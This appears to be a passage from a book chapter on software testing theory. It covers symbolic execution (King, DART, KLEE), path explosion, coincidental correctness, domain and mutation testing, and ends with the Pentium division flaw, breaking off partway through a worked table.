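The first leaf of the tree covers every input with Y at most 0, and POWER returns 1 for all of them. That is correct for Y = 0, if 0 to the power 0 is defined as 1. If the specification allows negative exponents, POWER is wrong for X = 2 and Y = −1, where the correct result is ½. The class is then not homogeneous, as with the faulty paths in the triangle and quadratic-equation programs. If the specification rules out negative exponents, the path is correct for every permitted input.

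The symbolic run makes this fault easier to notice, because its output includes the statement "if y < 1, return 1", which a reader can compare with the specification. King also lets the programmer write the specification into the program. An ASSUME statement at the start, such as Y ≥ 0, restricts the inputs. A PROVE statement at the end, such as Z = X^Y, makes the computer check that the path condition implies the required result. If the tree is finite, checking every leaf this way is the same process as proving the program correct.

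POWER's tree is infinite, so checking leaves one at a time never finishes. King uses a method due to Floyd, in which the programmer adds a statement that should be true every time the program reaches a certain point in the loop. For POWER, a suitable statement at line 3 is "Z = X^(J−1) and J ≤ Y + 1". It cuts the infinite tree into three short pieces:

- **From the start to line 3.** Z and J are both 1, so the statement becomes 1 = X^0 and 1 ≤ Y + 1. This is true if Y is at least 0.
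- **Once around the loop.** Suppose that the statement is true and Y ≥ J. Multiplying Z by X gives X^J, and J then goes up by 1, so Z is again X^(J−1) for the new J. The new J is at most Y + 1 because the old one was at most Y.
- **From line 3 to the end.** The statement is true and Y < J. Since J is also at most Y + 1, it must equal Y + 1, so Z is X^Y.

Three symbolic runs therefore prove POWER correct for every Y from 0 upwards. For Y = −1, the proof fails at the start, because 1 ≤ Y + 1 is false. However, somebody has to find the statement for the loop. King noted that such statements come from the problem the program is meant to solve, so a tool built only around the programming language cannot be expected to handle them all. He therefore thought symbolic testing would be useful sooner than full proofs.

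### Three idealizations

King states that this account describes an ideal. It assumes that integers can be as large as necessary, that the computer can explore infinite trees, and that a theorem prover can settle every branch test.

The assumption about integers fails on real machines. If X = 50,000 and Y = 2, the formula x² gives 2,500,000,000, which is too large for a signed 32-bit register. On a machine where results wrap round, POWER returns −1,794,967,296. Substituting into the formula then gives a different result from running the program, so commutativity fails and so does the deduction. The path condition was correct, and the input followed the predicted path, but the formula describes ordinary integer multiplication rather than the machine's.

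SUM still works when 32-bit integers wrap, because wrapping changes a value by a multiple of 2^32, which doesn't affect the final result. With A = B = 2 billion and C = −2 billion, A + B wraps to a negative number, but the later steps bring the result back to the correct 2 billion. SUM can fail in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a limited number of significant digits. A 64-bit floating-point number keeps about 16 digits, so with A = 1, B = 10^20 and C = −10^20, A + B rounds to 10^20 and the 1 is lost. B + C is 0, and SUM returns 0 although the true sum is 1. The simplification to a + b + c is therefore valid in algebra but not in floating-point arithmetic. King warned that many useful simplifications would violate commutativity for this reason.

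The theorem prover limits symbolic execution in a different way. Suppose a program with three positive integer inputs tests whether x³ + y³ = z³. No input passes, but proving this requires a case of Fermat's Last Theorem. No algorithm can settle every such question for programs that can add and multiply integers. If the prover fails, a symbolic executor may fork anyway and continue down a path that no real input follows. King concedes that a path is then no longer guaranteed to have a real input.

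### EFFIGY

King and colleagues at IBM began building a symbolic execution system called EFFIGY in 1973. It handled a small language with integer variables and one-dimensional arrays. Because execution trees can be infinite, EFFIGY let the user choose which branch to follow. When the system could not decide whether a test was true or false, the user could type "go true" or "go false", or add an assumption and have the system try again. The user could also save the state at a fork and return later to explore the other branch.

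One of King's demonstrations was a binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted array by repeatedly comparing it with the middle element of the part that remains. For an array of five elements, the execution tree has eleven leaves: five where the number matches an element, and six where it falls before, between or after them. The user supplied no actual values for the array or the number, so the eleven results cover every sorted array of five integers.

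King then replaced the positions 1 to 5 with N to N + 4 and again found eleven leaves, which showed that the program did not depend on any special property of the numbers 1 to 5. Neither run covers an array of six elements. When the array's length is also a symbol, the tree becomes infinite, and the user has to decide how much of it to explore, as in ordinary testing.

### Constraint solvers and mixed runs

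King described the practical use of EFFIGY as still quite limited. Gurfinkel attributes the method's revival in the 2000s to better constraint solvers, which are programs that look for values that make a formula true. A solver can show that a path is impossible or produce an input that follows it.

In 2005, Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, in *DART*, combined a solver with ordinary runs. Their tool runs a program on actual numbers and builds the path condition alongside. One of their examples amounts to this:

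```
1   if x != y then
2       if 2 * x = x + 10 then error
3   return 0
```

DART starts with random inputs, here x = 269167349 and y = 889801541. The run passes the test in line 1 and fails the one in line 2, so the path condition is "x ≠ y and 2x ≠ x + 10". Godefroid and colleagues describe the inputs that satisfy this condition as an equivalence class. To reach a different class, DART negates the last part of the condition and runs the solver on the result. The solver returns x = 10, and the second run triggers the error. A random test has about one chance in four billion of choosing 10 for a 32-bit x.

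The actual numbers also help when the solver can't handle a test. DART's solver works with linear constraints, in which inputs are multiplied only by constants. Consider this program:

```
1   if x * x * x > 0 then
2       if x > 0 and y = 10 then error
3   else
4       if x > 0 and y = 20 then error
```

Only the error in line 2 is possible, because line 4 requires x to be both positive and not positive. DART cannot reason about x³, so it follows whichever branch the run takes at line 1 and records no condition for it. If x is positive, DART then solves for y = 10 and finds the error. If x is negative, the run reaches line 4, and the solver returns a positive x with y = 20, but on the next run that x leads to line 2. The recorded condition left out the test in line 1, so it did not describe the inputs that reach line 4. DART detects that the run has departed from the predicted path and starts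 again with new random inputs.

In *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2018) call such a departure a path divergence. In their example, a program calls an outside function that replaces x with its absolute value, and then tests whether x is negative. A tool that can't analyze the function predicts that x = −1 will pass the test, but the function has already changed x to 1. An input can therefore satisfy the path condition the tool computed without following the path.

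DART therefore records whether it has had to simplify anything. Godefroid and colleagues prove that any error it reports comes with an input that causes it. If DART has made no simplification that might hide a path and stops on its own without reporting an error, it has explored every path and no input can cause an error. If it has made such a simplification and finds no error, it keeps running until someone stops it.

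The early results were impressive for finding faults. In a small air-conditioning controller, an error occurs only if the program receives message 3 (the door closes) and then message 0 (the room is hot). Two random 32-bit messages have a one in 2^64 chance of being this pair. DART found the error in seven runs, in less than a second. It also found ways to crash 65 percent of about 600 functions in oSIP, an open-source library for internet telephony.

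### KLEE and the GNU Coreutils

In *KLEE* (2008), Cadar, Dunbar and Engler applied their symbolic execution tool of the same name to all 89 programs in the GNU Coreutils, the standard Unix commands for tasks such as listing, copying and sorting files. They tested the whole collection to avoid selecting only programs on which the tool did well. They ran KLEE on most programs for about an hour each, with up to three symbolic command-line arguments, the longest of ten characters, and eight symbolic bytes each in a file and in standard input.

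In runs where every system call (a program's request to the operating system) succeeded, KLEE produced 3,321 test inputs, which together executed 79.9 percent of the lines in the 89 programs, excluding shared library code. Tests from further runs, in which KLEE simulated failing calls, raised the figure to 84.5 percent. The developers' own tests, built up over fifteen years, reached 67.7 percent. KLEE's tests covered at least 62.6 percent of every program. KLEE also found ten bugs that crashed programs, three of which dated back to at least 1992. Across all their experiments, Cadar and colleagues checked 452 programs and found 56 serious bugs. Baldoni and colleagues report that symbolic execution also revealed nearly 30 percent of the bugs that Microsoft found by testing Windows 7 with generated files.

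KLEE removes one of King's idealizations, because its formulas describe the machine's integer operations down to individual bits. It can therefore find faults that appear only when a number overflows. It found one in the 32-bit version of the HiStar operating system, where a faulty overflow check allowed a malicious program to reach memory outside its control.

KLEE also splits paths more finely than the program's own IF statements do. Before every division or memory access, it checks whether any input allowed by the path condition would cause an error. For an integer version of the quadratic-equation program, it would check whether 2a can be zero when b² − 4ac is zero, and the solver would return a case such as a = 0 and b = 0. The tester would not have to think of that case or find it by chance.

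One of the old Coreutils bugs shows why this is valuable. The program pr, which prepares text for printing, computes the distance to the next tab stop as T − (position mod T), where T is the tab width. It reserves space for T characters. With T = 8 and position 3, the distance is 5, which fits. But backspaces in a file can make the position negative. At position −3, the remainder in C is −3, so the distance is 11, and the program writes 11 characters into space for 8. Tests in which the position never became negative would not have exposed the bug, however many were run.

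But Cadar and colleagues point out that KLEE detects only low-level errors and violations of conditions that a programmer has written down, whereas the developers' tests usually compare the program's output with the expected output. A version of POWER that returned 0 for everything would not crash, so KLEE would report no error.

As a partial remedy, Cadar and colleagues take two programs that should do the same thing, run both on the same symbols, and check whether their outputs can differ. Their small example compares the ordinary operation for finding the remainder of x divided by y with a version that, when y is a power of two, keeps only the low-order binary digits of x. For instance, 13 is 1101 in binary, and its last three digits, 101, give 5, the remainder after dividing by 8. KLEE follows one path on which y is a power of two and another on which it isn't. The solver shows that no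 values on either path make the outputs differ, which proves the two methods equivalent for every x and every nonzero y.

They did the same for 67 of the Coreutils and their counterparts in BusyBox, a collection of smaller versions for embedded devices. KLEE found that the BusyBox version of comm, which compares files, could treat two different files as identical. This method uses one program as the specification for the other, so it cannot reveal a mistake that both contain. For large programs, KLEE establishes equivalence only on the paths it has explored.

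### Path explosion

KLEE reached most lines of the Coreutils in an hour, but that is very different from exploring most paths. Even hostid, a command that prints a computer's numerical identifier, led to 95,982 unfinished paths at one time. The average peak for the Coreutils was 51,385, with memory limited to one gigabyte. In a comparison on 15 of the programs, about 30 percent of the paths KLEE had created were still unfinished when its time ran out. KLEE's results apply only to the paths it has completed.

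This growth in the number of paths is called path explosion. Godefroid and colleagues encountered it when they used DART to look for a known attack on a 400-line implementation of a security protocol. In their more realistic model of an attacker, DART explored all sequences of one message in 5 runs, two messages in 85 runs and three messages in 6,260 runs. It found the attack at four messages, after 328,459 runs and 18 minutes.

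Loops are a common cause. *Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads TIFF image files. Each file gives the number of entries in its directory as a 16-bit number. If that number is a symbol, the loop that reads the entries can fork at each of up to 65,535 repetitions. The library routine that compares two strings can also fork at every character, even though the comparison appears as a single test in the source code.

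Tools can postpone the problem by choosing which path to continue first. KLEE alternates between random choices that favor paths with few forks and choices likely to reach new code soon. This finds faults earlier but doesn't reduce the number of paths. Godefroid observes in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* that executing every possible path does not scale to large, realistic programs, and proposes building the analysis from smaller parts. If a procedure has ten paths and a program calls it three times in a row, the paths can combine in 1,000 ways, but a tool can analyze the ten paths once and reuse the results. The solver then has to handle the combinations in larger formulas.

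### Files, networks and floating point

Programs also depend on their environment. When a program reads a file, the symbolic executor has to account for what the operating system could return. Cadar and colleagues wrote about 2,500 lines of code to model about 40 operating-system calls. Their symbolic file system has a single directory with a fixed number of files, each of fixed size. A path condition built with this model describes the program's behavior under those simplifications, and the real system may behave in ways the model leaves out.

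The choice of model can greatly affect how much of a program the tests cover. KLEE's tests for pwd, which prints the name of the current directory, covered only 21.2 percent of its lines when every system call succeeded. Once KLEE also simulated failing calls, the figure rose to 72.6 percent. Much of the program handles failures, and no choice of ordinary arguments would have reached that code.

The 2008 version of KLEE did not support symbolic floating-point numbers. As SUM shows, treating them as exact real numbers would produce wrong formulas. Baldoni and colleagues list imprecise models of floating-point operations among the causes of path divergence, and they call non-linear arithmetic a major obstacle for solvers. Both limits matter for neural networks, which usually calculate in floating point, although a version of the method still works on small networks.

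### The state of the art in 2025 and 2026

Path explosion remains the main obstacle to symbolic execution. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) says that path explosion limits the method to programs of moderate size or to a bounded depth of execution. Much recent work therefore aims to find faults within a time limit, and some of it uses language models to decide where to look.

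In *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) have a language model mark lines of code that might contain a security fault. Their version of KLEE favors paths that lead to the marked lines and tries to leave loops that contain none. It found 87 distinct violations, 24 percent more than EMPC, an earlier tool for choosing paths. *SseRex* (2026), a tool for programs on the Solana blockchain, similarly skips paths that cannot lead to the code under investigation, such as those that only print an error message and stop. Neither approach supports a conclusion about the paths it leaves unexplored. If the language model fails to mark a faulty line, the search may never reach it.

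Zhu and colleagues built Symbolon, which has a language model rewrite the program itself so that KLEE can get through it. For the TIFF reader, it limits the loop to 23 entries, the most that fit in the 300-byte test file, and replaces a hard-to-solve buffer size with a constant. Zhu and colleagues ran KLEE for 12 hours at a time on 32 widely used programs, including SQLite and OpenSSL, with each of 16 strategies for choosing paths. In 69 of the 512 combinations where Symbolon later made progress, KLEE's tests for the original program had covered no lines. Across the 32 programs, Symbolon increased the number of lines covered by an average factor of 3.69.

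Some of the reported savings are smaller than they look. Zhu and colleagues report a 29.2-fold reduction in peak memory, averaging the ratios for individual programs. Average peak memory fell from 18,890 to 6,684 megabytes, a factor of 2.8. The gains in coverage do not depend on this calculation. The work contributed to finding 21 previously unknown bugs in the Linux kernel, two of which the maintainers had acknowledged when the paper appeared.

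The rewritten program can behave differently from the original, so its path conditions may not accurately describe the original's paths. Zhu and colleagues therefore run every generated input on the original program, which ensures that any crashes and line coverage they observe are real. But each run is an ordinary test of one input. Symbolon gains coverage by giving up the deduction that distinguished King's method from ordinary testing.

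Merging paths preserves more of the deduction. *Forbench* (2026), which applies a related method called symbolic simulation, can replace several states with one broader state that includes them all. In POWER, for example, a tool could merge the copy where Z = x and J = 2 with the copy where Z = x² and J = 3. In the merged state, J is 2 or 3 and Z is any integer. If a property holds for the merged state, it holds for both originals. But the merged state also includes combinations that no input produces, such as x = 3, J = 2 and Z = 7. A failure in the merged state may therefore be a false alarm, so someone has to check whether a real input can cause it.

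Researchers who want a proof usually limit the size of the input. *Verifying a Sparse Matrix Algorithm Using Symbolic Execution* (2025) explains that the user typically limits a data structure to a small size but leaves the values in it unrestricted. The computer can then explore every path and check all values for structures up to that size, much as EFFIGY did for arrays of five elements. To conclude that the program also works for larger structures, the user needs either an inductive proof, like the one for POWER, or the assumption that Bernot calls a regularity hypothesis.

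## When one test per path is enough

Symbolic execution gives a tester a formula for everything a program returns on a path. A tester who runs the program on actual numbers sees only one output at a time. This program is supposed to return the square of x:

```
1   return x + x
```

A program that is meant to return x² but returns 2x can be written without branches, so every input follows the same path. A tester who tries x = 0 and x = 2 gets 0 and 4, which are both correct, but x = 3 gives 6 instead of 9. The two formulas are equal only where x(x − 2) = 0, so the program is wrong for every number except the two tested.

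### Coincidental correctness

Testers use the term coincidental correctness when a wrong computation produces a right output. Running every path is no protection. Morell and Hamlet (1981), in *Error Propagation and Elimination in Computer Programs*, give this program for finding the larger of two numbers:

```
1   if a > b then max = a
2   else max = -a
```

The tests (1, −1) and (−1, 1) run both paths, and the program passes both tests. But on (2, 5) it wrongly returns −2, because the second path gives the right answer only when b = −a. Martin (1976), in *Program Testing and Conditional Correctness*, proved that testing all paths is insufficient and highly redundant.

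A later step can also hide an earlier mistake. Richardson and Thompson (1987), in *An Analysis of Test Data Selection Criteria Using the RELAY Model*, call this extremely common. In their example, a program sets X to U × V instead of B × V, and one branch later multiplies X by B and outputs the result. That branch exposes the mistake only if the run takes it, U and B differ, and V and B are both nonzero. If V is 0, U × V and B × V are both 0, so the output is correct despite the mistake.

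### Why no strategy works for every program

A better method of choosing tests cannot always prevent such coincidences. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, calls a set of tests reliable if it reveals an error whenever the program is wrong. (Goodenough and Gerhart used the same word for a criterion whose test sets either all pass or all fail.) A reliable set exists for every program, because one failing input is enough if the program is wrong, and any set will do if it is right. It is hard to find such a set without already knowing whether the program is right, and Howden proved that no algorithm can produce one for every program.

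The halting problem shows why no algorithm can supply a finite, reliable set of tests for every program. For any program M, we can build a second program P that takes a whole number n, runs M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has finished by then and 0 if it hasn't. If P's specification is "always return 0", then P is correct exactly when M never finishes. An algorithm that supplied a finite, reliable set of tests for P would therefore let us find out whether M ever finishes, by running those tests. Turing proved that no algorithm can answer that question for every M.

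To get a guarantee, the tester therefore has to know something about the program beforehand. According to *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), knowing a finite set of programs that contains both the program under test and a correct one is enough. A finite number of tests then settles whether the two are equivalent, because the tests only have to distinguish among the programs in the set. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of the set. For a million programs, the base-2 logarithm is about 20.

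### Polynomials and the d + 1 argument

The set of candidates can also be infinite if they all have a suitable form. Suppose the tester knows that the program's formula on a path and the formula required by the specification are both polynomials in x of degree at most d. Their difference is then also a polynomial of degree at most d. Unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at no more than d points, because each such point r contributes a factor (x − r). So if the program passes at d + 1 different points on the path, the difference is zero everywhere and the program is right for every input on the path.

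For the squaring program d is 2, so three tests are enough. The faulty program matches x² only at 0 and 2, so a third test anywhere else exposes the fault. Two tests are never enough, because for any two test inputs r and s, the polynomial x² + (x − r)(x − s) agrees with x² at both.

The tester only needs a limit on the degree of the program's formula, not the formula itself, and can get that limit by reading the path. A path with a single multiplication can't produce a power higher than x², but repeated squaring doubles the degree, so ten multiplications can reach x^1024. If the tester sets the limit too low, a wrong program can pass. For example, if the specification requires x², a program that returns x² + x(x − 2)(x − 3) passes at 0, 2 and 3 but returns 24 instead of 16 at 4. The specification also has to be a polynomial within the limit. If it requires the absolute value of x and the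 program returns x, a million tests on positive numbers will pass even though the program is wrong for every negative number.

The argument also relies on a product being zero only when one of its factors is zero. Integers that wrap round at 32 bits lack this property, since 2 × 2^31 comes out as 0. A program that returns x + 2^31·x instead of x is therefore right for every even x, and two tests at even inputs would miss the error, although two tests should be enough for a polynomial of degree 1. Testing at consecutive integers, here 0 and 1, restores the guarantee. The values of a polynomial of degree d at d + 1 consecutive integers determine all its other values by addition and subtraction, which still work when integers wrap.

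In 1978 Howden developed this kind of reasoning into what he called algebraic program testing. It treats testing as a question of whether the program under test is equivalent to a hypothetical correct version. The tester looks for a class of programs in which any two that agree on certain tests must agree on every input. If the correct version belongs to the class, passing those tests proves the program correct. Howden's main theorem covered programs that perform sequences of computations on array elements.

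### Cases where a single test is enough

Geller's *Test Data as an Aid in Proving Program Correctness* considers functions that add some of their inputs, subtract others and then add a constant. Two functions that add and subtract the same inputs can differ only in the constant, so one test shows whether they are equal. For example, the number of days from the yth to the xth of a month, counting both, is x − y + 1. If a tester knows that a program's formula has the form x − y + k, it is enough to set x and y to 5 and check that the result is 1, because a program with the wrong constant would be wrong on every input. Geller used this theorem to help verify a program that counts the days between two dates in a year.

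Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, prove something similar for small programs that only take lists apart and join the pieces in a new order. If such a program has no branches and does no unnecessary work, one test is enough, provided that all the input items are different, because you can then tell where each output item came from. A program that should reverse a two-item list but leaves it unchanged passes the test (7, 7), but any program of this kind that passes the test (7, 8) reverses every two-item list.

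Both results require someone to establish the form of the program first. Geller shows what testing and proof each contribute, using a function that returns x − 10 if x is at least 101 and otherwise applies itself twice, starting from x + 11. It should return 91 for every whole number up to 101. Geller runs it on the eleven numbers from 91 to 101 and gets 91 each time, then proves that the calculation for any smaller number comes down to applying the function repeatedly to one of those eleven. This short proof extends the eleven test results to infinitely many inputs.

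### Several variables

A linear function of n variables has n + 1 coefficients, one for each variable and one constant, so n + 1 tests can determine it if the test points are in general position. Zhu, Hall and May define this to mean that subtracting one point from each of the others gives n linearly independent differences. For two variables, the three points must not lie on a line.

Their survey uses the example of a company that charges £5 for each unit of one product and £10 for each unit of another, so x units of the first and y units of the second cost 5x + 10y before discounts. Suppose the programmer swaps the prices and writes 10x + 5y. The program passes tests at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) because the swap makes no difference when x equals y. Tests at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) would expose this mistake and any other that left the formula linear.

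Higher powers can require many more tests. If a polynomial has n variables and none appears with a power above d, a guarantee can require (d + 1)^n tests, which is 59,049 for ten variables and d = 2. DeMillo and Lipton found in 1978 that random tests need far fewer if the tester accepts a small chance of error. If the tester picks each variable's value at random from a set of s values, a wrong polynomial passes one test with probability at most dn/s. Lipton (2009) recalls in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* that they wrote the paper for software engineers and stated the result informally.

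The reason is clearest with two variables, x and y. The difference between the program's formula and the correct one is then a polynomial in x whose coefficients are polynomials in y. If the difference isn't zero everywhere, at least one coefficient isn't either, and a random y makes that coefficient zero with probability at most d/s. If the coefficient isn't zero at that y, the difference becomes a nonzero polynomial in x, and a random x makes it zero with probability at most d/s. The difference is therefore zero at a random point with probability at most 2d/s, and each further variable adds another d/s to this bound.

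With ten variables, d = 2 and 1,000 values to choose from, a wrong program passes one random test with probability at most 2 percent, and three independent tests with probability at most eight in a million. An incorrect polynomial of limited degree gives wrong answers on at least 98 percent of these inputs. Hamlet and Taylor's estimates ran to millions of tests because an arbitrary program can fail on a far smaller share of its inputs.

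### Testing the borders of a path

So far, the inputs have followed the right path, and only the formula on it could be wrong. Howden calls a mistake in the formula a computation error, and the squaring program has one. In a domain error, a fault in the program's branching sends an input down the wrong path. The triangle program that returned "isosceles" for (1, 1, 5) had this kind of error, because that input should have taken the path that ends in "not a triangle".

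White and Cohen (1980), in *A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing*, designed a method for detecting domain errors. The tester places tests on and just beside each border of the set of inputs that follow a path. Suppose a shop sells two goods by weight and gives a 5 percent discount on large orders:

```
1   total = 5*x + 10*y
2   if total <= 200 then charge total
3   else charge 0.95 * total
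```

The border between the two paths is the line 5x + 10y = 200, which runs from (0, 20) to (40, 0). The tester chooses these endpoints, A and B, and a third point, C = (20, 10.01), which lies between them and just across the border. The program charges £200 for A, £200 for B and £190.10 for C. The tester needs someone who can say whether each charge is correct, but doesn't need to know where the border should be. The table shows what happens under four possible specifications.

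| Orders that should get the discount | A should cost | B should cost | C should cost | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x + 10y over 200 | £200 | £200 | £190.10 | none |
| 5x + 10y over 250 | £200 | £200 | £200.10 | C |
| 5x + 10y over 150 | £190 | £190 | £190.10 | A and B |
| 4x + 12y over 200 | £190 | £200 | £190.10 | A |

If all three tests pass, the correct border must have A and B on one side and C on the other. Any straight line that separates them this way must pass through the thin triangle between the three points, which shrinks as the tester moves C closer to the border. White and Cohen guarantee that the tests detect any border error larger than the distance from C to the border.

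Zhu, Hall and May describe using a single point off the border to detect parallel shifts, and say that detecting a tilt takes as many points off the border as on it. Their definition doesn't require C to lie between A and B, so a tilted border can go undetected. With tests at (10, 15), (20, 10) and (38, 1.01), the program passes even if the discount should apply only when 8x + 10y is over 300. In that case, it charges £237.50 for (0, 25), which should cost £250. When C lies between A and B, one off-border test also catches tilts, as in the last row of the table.

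With N inputs, each border needs N tests on it and one beside it. In a later paper, reprinted in Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann (1983), *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology*, White, Cohen and Zeil put the maximum at N + 3 per border when the program can also test whether two quantities are equal. A path with 20 comparisons in a program with ten inputs therefore needs at most 260 tests. The number of tests per path grows linearly with both the inputs and the comparisons, but the number of paths does not, and White considers the total number of tests unacceptable for any practical program. He also concludes that one test per path, a common recommendation at the time, is inadequate for even a modest attempt at reliable testing.

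Testing a single path can miss a mistake in a comparison. If the path sets A to 1, for example, then "B > 0" and "B + A > 1" always give the same result, and only a path that gives A another value can reveal the difference. Zeil and White, who were looking for ways to test fewer paths, proved that testing any one comparison requires at most one more path than the total number of input variables and program variables. The proof holds for programs that satisfy the domain strategy's assumptions, and it doesn't provide an efficient way to find the smallest set of paths.

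### What the domain strategy assumes

The guarantee requires both the program's borders and the correct borders to be straight. Each branch must also test a single comparison, neighboring paths must compute different functions, and inputs must vary continuously so that the tester can place C as close to the border as needed. White and colleagues consider these requirements manageable. They found that with whole-number inputs, the method fails only when a path's domain is about as small as the gaps between the numbers.

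The assumption that no test is coincidentally correct is harder to defend. In *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis*, Hierons gives the example of a utility company that takes 20 percent off the electricity charge for customers who buy at least b units of water. A tester checks the border with a customer who buys exactly b units of water and no electricity. The electricity charge is zero, so the bill is the same with or without the discount. The program would pass this test even if it started the discount at ten times b.

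Hierons's remedy is to choose inputs for which the two rules require different outputs, which here means any customer who buys some electricity. The outputs must also differ after rounding. If a unit of electricity costs 10 pence and bills are in whole pence, a customer who buys 0.01 units is no more useful as a test than one who buys none. Choosing inputs this way removes the coincidences that a tester can predict from the specification, but the program may contain a wrong formula that the specification doesn't mention. White argues that Howden's impossibility result applies here too, because no procedure can decide whether a program passed a test only by coincidence.

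The strategy also assumes that the program has no missing paths. The file converter whose programmer forgot about PDF had a missing path, and because its code didn't distinguish PDF from other formats, there was no border to test. Howden pointed out that this problem is worst when the missing condition is an equality, such as a special rule for customers who buy exactly 37 units. No method that works from the program's paths can systematically discover that such a rule is missing. Geller writes that programmers forget special cases quite often, so this assumption excludes a common kind of mistake.

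### The competent programmer hypothesis

Testers usually defend such limits by saying that programmers write nearly correct code. Budd and colleagues call this the competent programmer hypothesis. In their formal version, either the program is correct or some program close to it is. The tester specifies a set of close programs and looks for tests that distinguish the original, by its output, from each one that isn't equivalent to it. If the original passes all these tests, it must be correct, because the tests have ruled out every alternative.

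The tester makes small changes to the program to produce variants called mutants. For "x + x", one obvious mutant is "x * x". It returns the same outputs at 0 and 2, so the tester has to add another test, such as x = 3, to tell the two apart, and that test exposes the fault. The hypothesis works well here because a competent programmer might easily type the wrong operator, and considering that mistake leads the tester directly to the missing test.

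But the tester has to decide how close to the original the programs in the set must be. If the set is too large, the tester can't handle it. Budd and colleagues prove that an automatic method of generating the tests would also decide whether the original is equivalent to each program in the set, which is impossible for most interesting sets. If the set contains only single changes, the tester has to assume that tests which catch these will also catch combinations of them, which Budd and colleagues call the coupling effect. They prove it for decision tables, which list the actions to take for each combination of yes-or-no conditions, provided that no two rules in a table lead to the same actions. Without that restriction it can fail. They give two tables with four conditions that agree on eight tests, enough to rule out any one change to the first table, but disagree on another of the 16 possible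 inputs.

Morell and Hamlet report that empirical studies found mutation testing quite effective, though resource-intensive. This is evidence that mutants lead testers to useful tests, but a proof of correctness requires the correct program always to be in the set. Morell and Hamlet say that, to keep the number of mutants manageable, testers commonly exclude the insertion of arbitrary statements and arbitrary changes to the order in which a program can execute its statements. Fixing the triangle program required such a change in order, because the check for impossible triangles had to come before the checks for equal sides. A competent programmer could easily have put these checks in the wrong order. The converter needed new code for PDF files, so its correct version would also be missing from the set, and the converter could pass every test the mutants called for without that code.

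## The Pentium division flaw: the same steps with wrong table entries

In the programs so far, branches determine what happens to an input, so a tester can learn a good deal from the execution path. The division circuit in Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, instead put every pair of numbers through the same loop and looked up each digit of the answer in a stored table. Some of the table's entries were wrong, so about one division in nine billion gave an incorrect result.

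### Division by table lookup

The hard part of long division is choosing the next digit of the quotient. The Pentium used a method called SRT division, after its inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, and worked in base 4. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, describes it as a short loop. The dividend and the divisor d are first scaled to lie between 1 and 2, and the partial remainder p starts out equal to the dividend. Each round then does two things:

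```
1   q = the table's digit for p and d   (-2, -1, 0, 1 or 2)
2   p = 4 * (p - q*d)
```

The quotient is the first digit, plus a quarter of the second, plus a sixteenth of the third, and so on. Dividing 1.875 by 1 gives the digits 2, −1 and 2. The remainder goes from 1.875 to −0.5, then 2, then 0. The quotient is 2 − 1/4 + 2/16 = 1.875.

Negative digits let the chip correct for a digit that was slightly too large. They also allow some choice of digit. At −0.5 the table could have given 0 instead of −1, and the digits would have been 2, 0 and −2, which also add up to 1.875.

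However, the remaining digits can compensate only up to a limit. If they are all 2, they add up to 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3, so p must stay between −8/3 d and 8/3 d. A digit q keeps it there if p is within 2/3 d of q × d. Once p is out of range, no later digits can produce the right quotient. Edelman calls it a popular misconception that SRT division can correct mistakes in general.

Because the digit only has to be roughly right, a few leading bits of the remainder p and the divisor d are enough to choose it. The Pentium's table had 2,048 cells, with 16 columns for divisors from 1 to 2 and 128 rows for remainders from −8 to 8, each row covering a range of 1/8. For speed, the chip stored the remainder as two numbers that add up to it, and it added only their leading bits for the lookup. It could therefore read one row too low, so the digit in that row had to be valid too. *Anatomy of the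 Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) reports that every division ran through the loop exactly 34 times.

### The missing entries

Five cells near the top of the table should have contained 2 but contained 0. One of them was the cell for divisors from 23/16 to 24/16 and remainders from 3.875 to 4. The chip needs this cell because the remainder for those divisors can be anything up to 8/3 × 24/16 = 4.

Intel said that a script left out a few entries when it copied the table into the circuit. Janeba's *The Pentium Problem* mentions a rival account, in which someone wrongly proved that the chip would never use these entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) supports a third explanation. It reconstructs the table from the pattern of transistors under a microscope and finds 16 missing entries, 11 of which no division can reach. A single mathematical mistake would explain all 16. Because the chip may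 read one row too low, whoever calculated the table had to lower some of the boundaries between digits by 1/8, but the top boundary should have stayed at 4. Lowering it to 3.875 removes exactly the cell described above. Pratt had already suspected this mistake without seeing the table.

### How Nicely found the fault

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) on several computers. On 4 October 1994, he noticed that the results from a Pentium and an older 486 differed by far more than rounding could explain (Nicely 2011, *Pentium FDIV flaw*). He narrowed the search to a single pair of primes and found that the Pentium returned a wrong value for 1/824633702441.

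He then had to rule out other causes. He had found a fault in his compiler that summer, so he repeated the division in other software. He also tried a second Pentium with a different circuit board, then a 486 with the same kind of data bus, and finally a Pentium on display in an office-supply store. He called Intel on 24 October but got no useful answer, so on 30 October he emailed several people to ask them to check their machines. Intel had already found the flaw in its own tests a few months earlier and was preparing a corrected chip.

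The divisor, 824633702441, matters because it is just below 3 × 2^38, and it is prime only by coincidence. Scaled to lie between 1 and 2, it is about 1.49999997, at the very edge of one of the five faulty columns.

### A wrong division step by step

Tim Coe, a chip designer who worked out the Pentium's division method from its wrong answers, found a much larger error. Nicely gives the two results:

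| | 4195835 / 3145727 |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.333820449136241… |
| Flawed Pentium | 1.333739068902037… |

The divisor is 3 × 2^20 − 1, which scales to 1.4999995, in the same column as Nicely's. The dividend scales to 1.000365. Working through the loop with the thresholds that Edelman gives for this column produces these lookups:

| Lookup | Partial remainder | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1 |
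| 2 | −1.999 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.994 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.977 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.906 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.626 | −1 |
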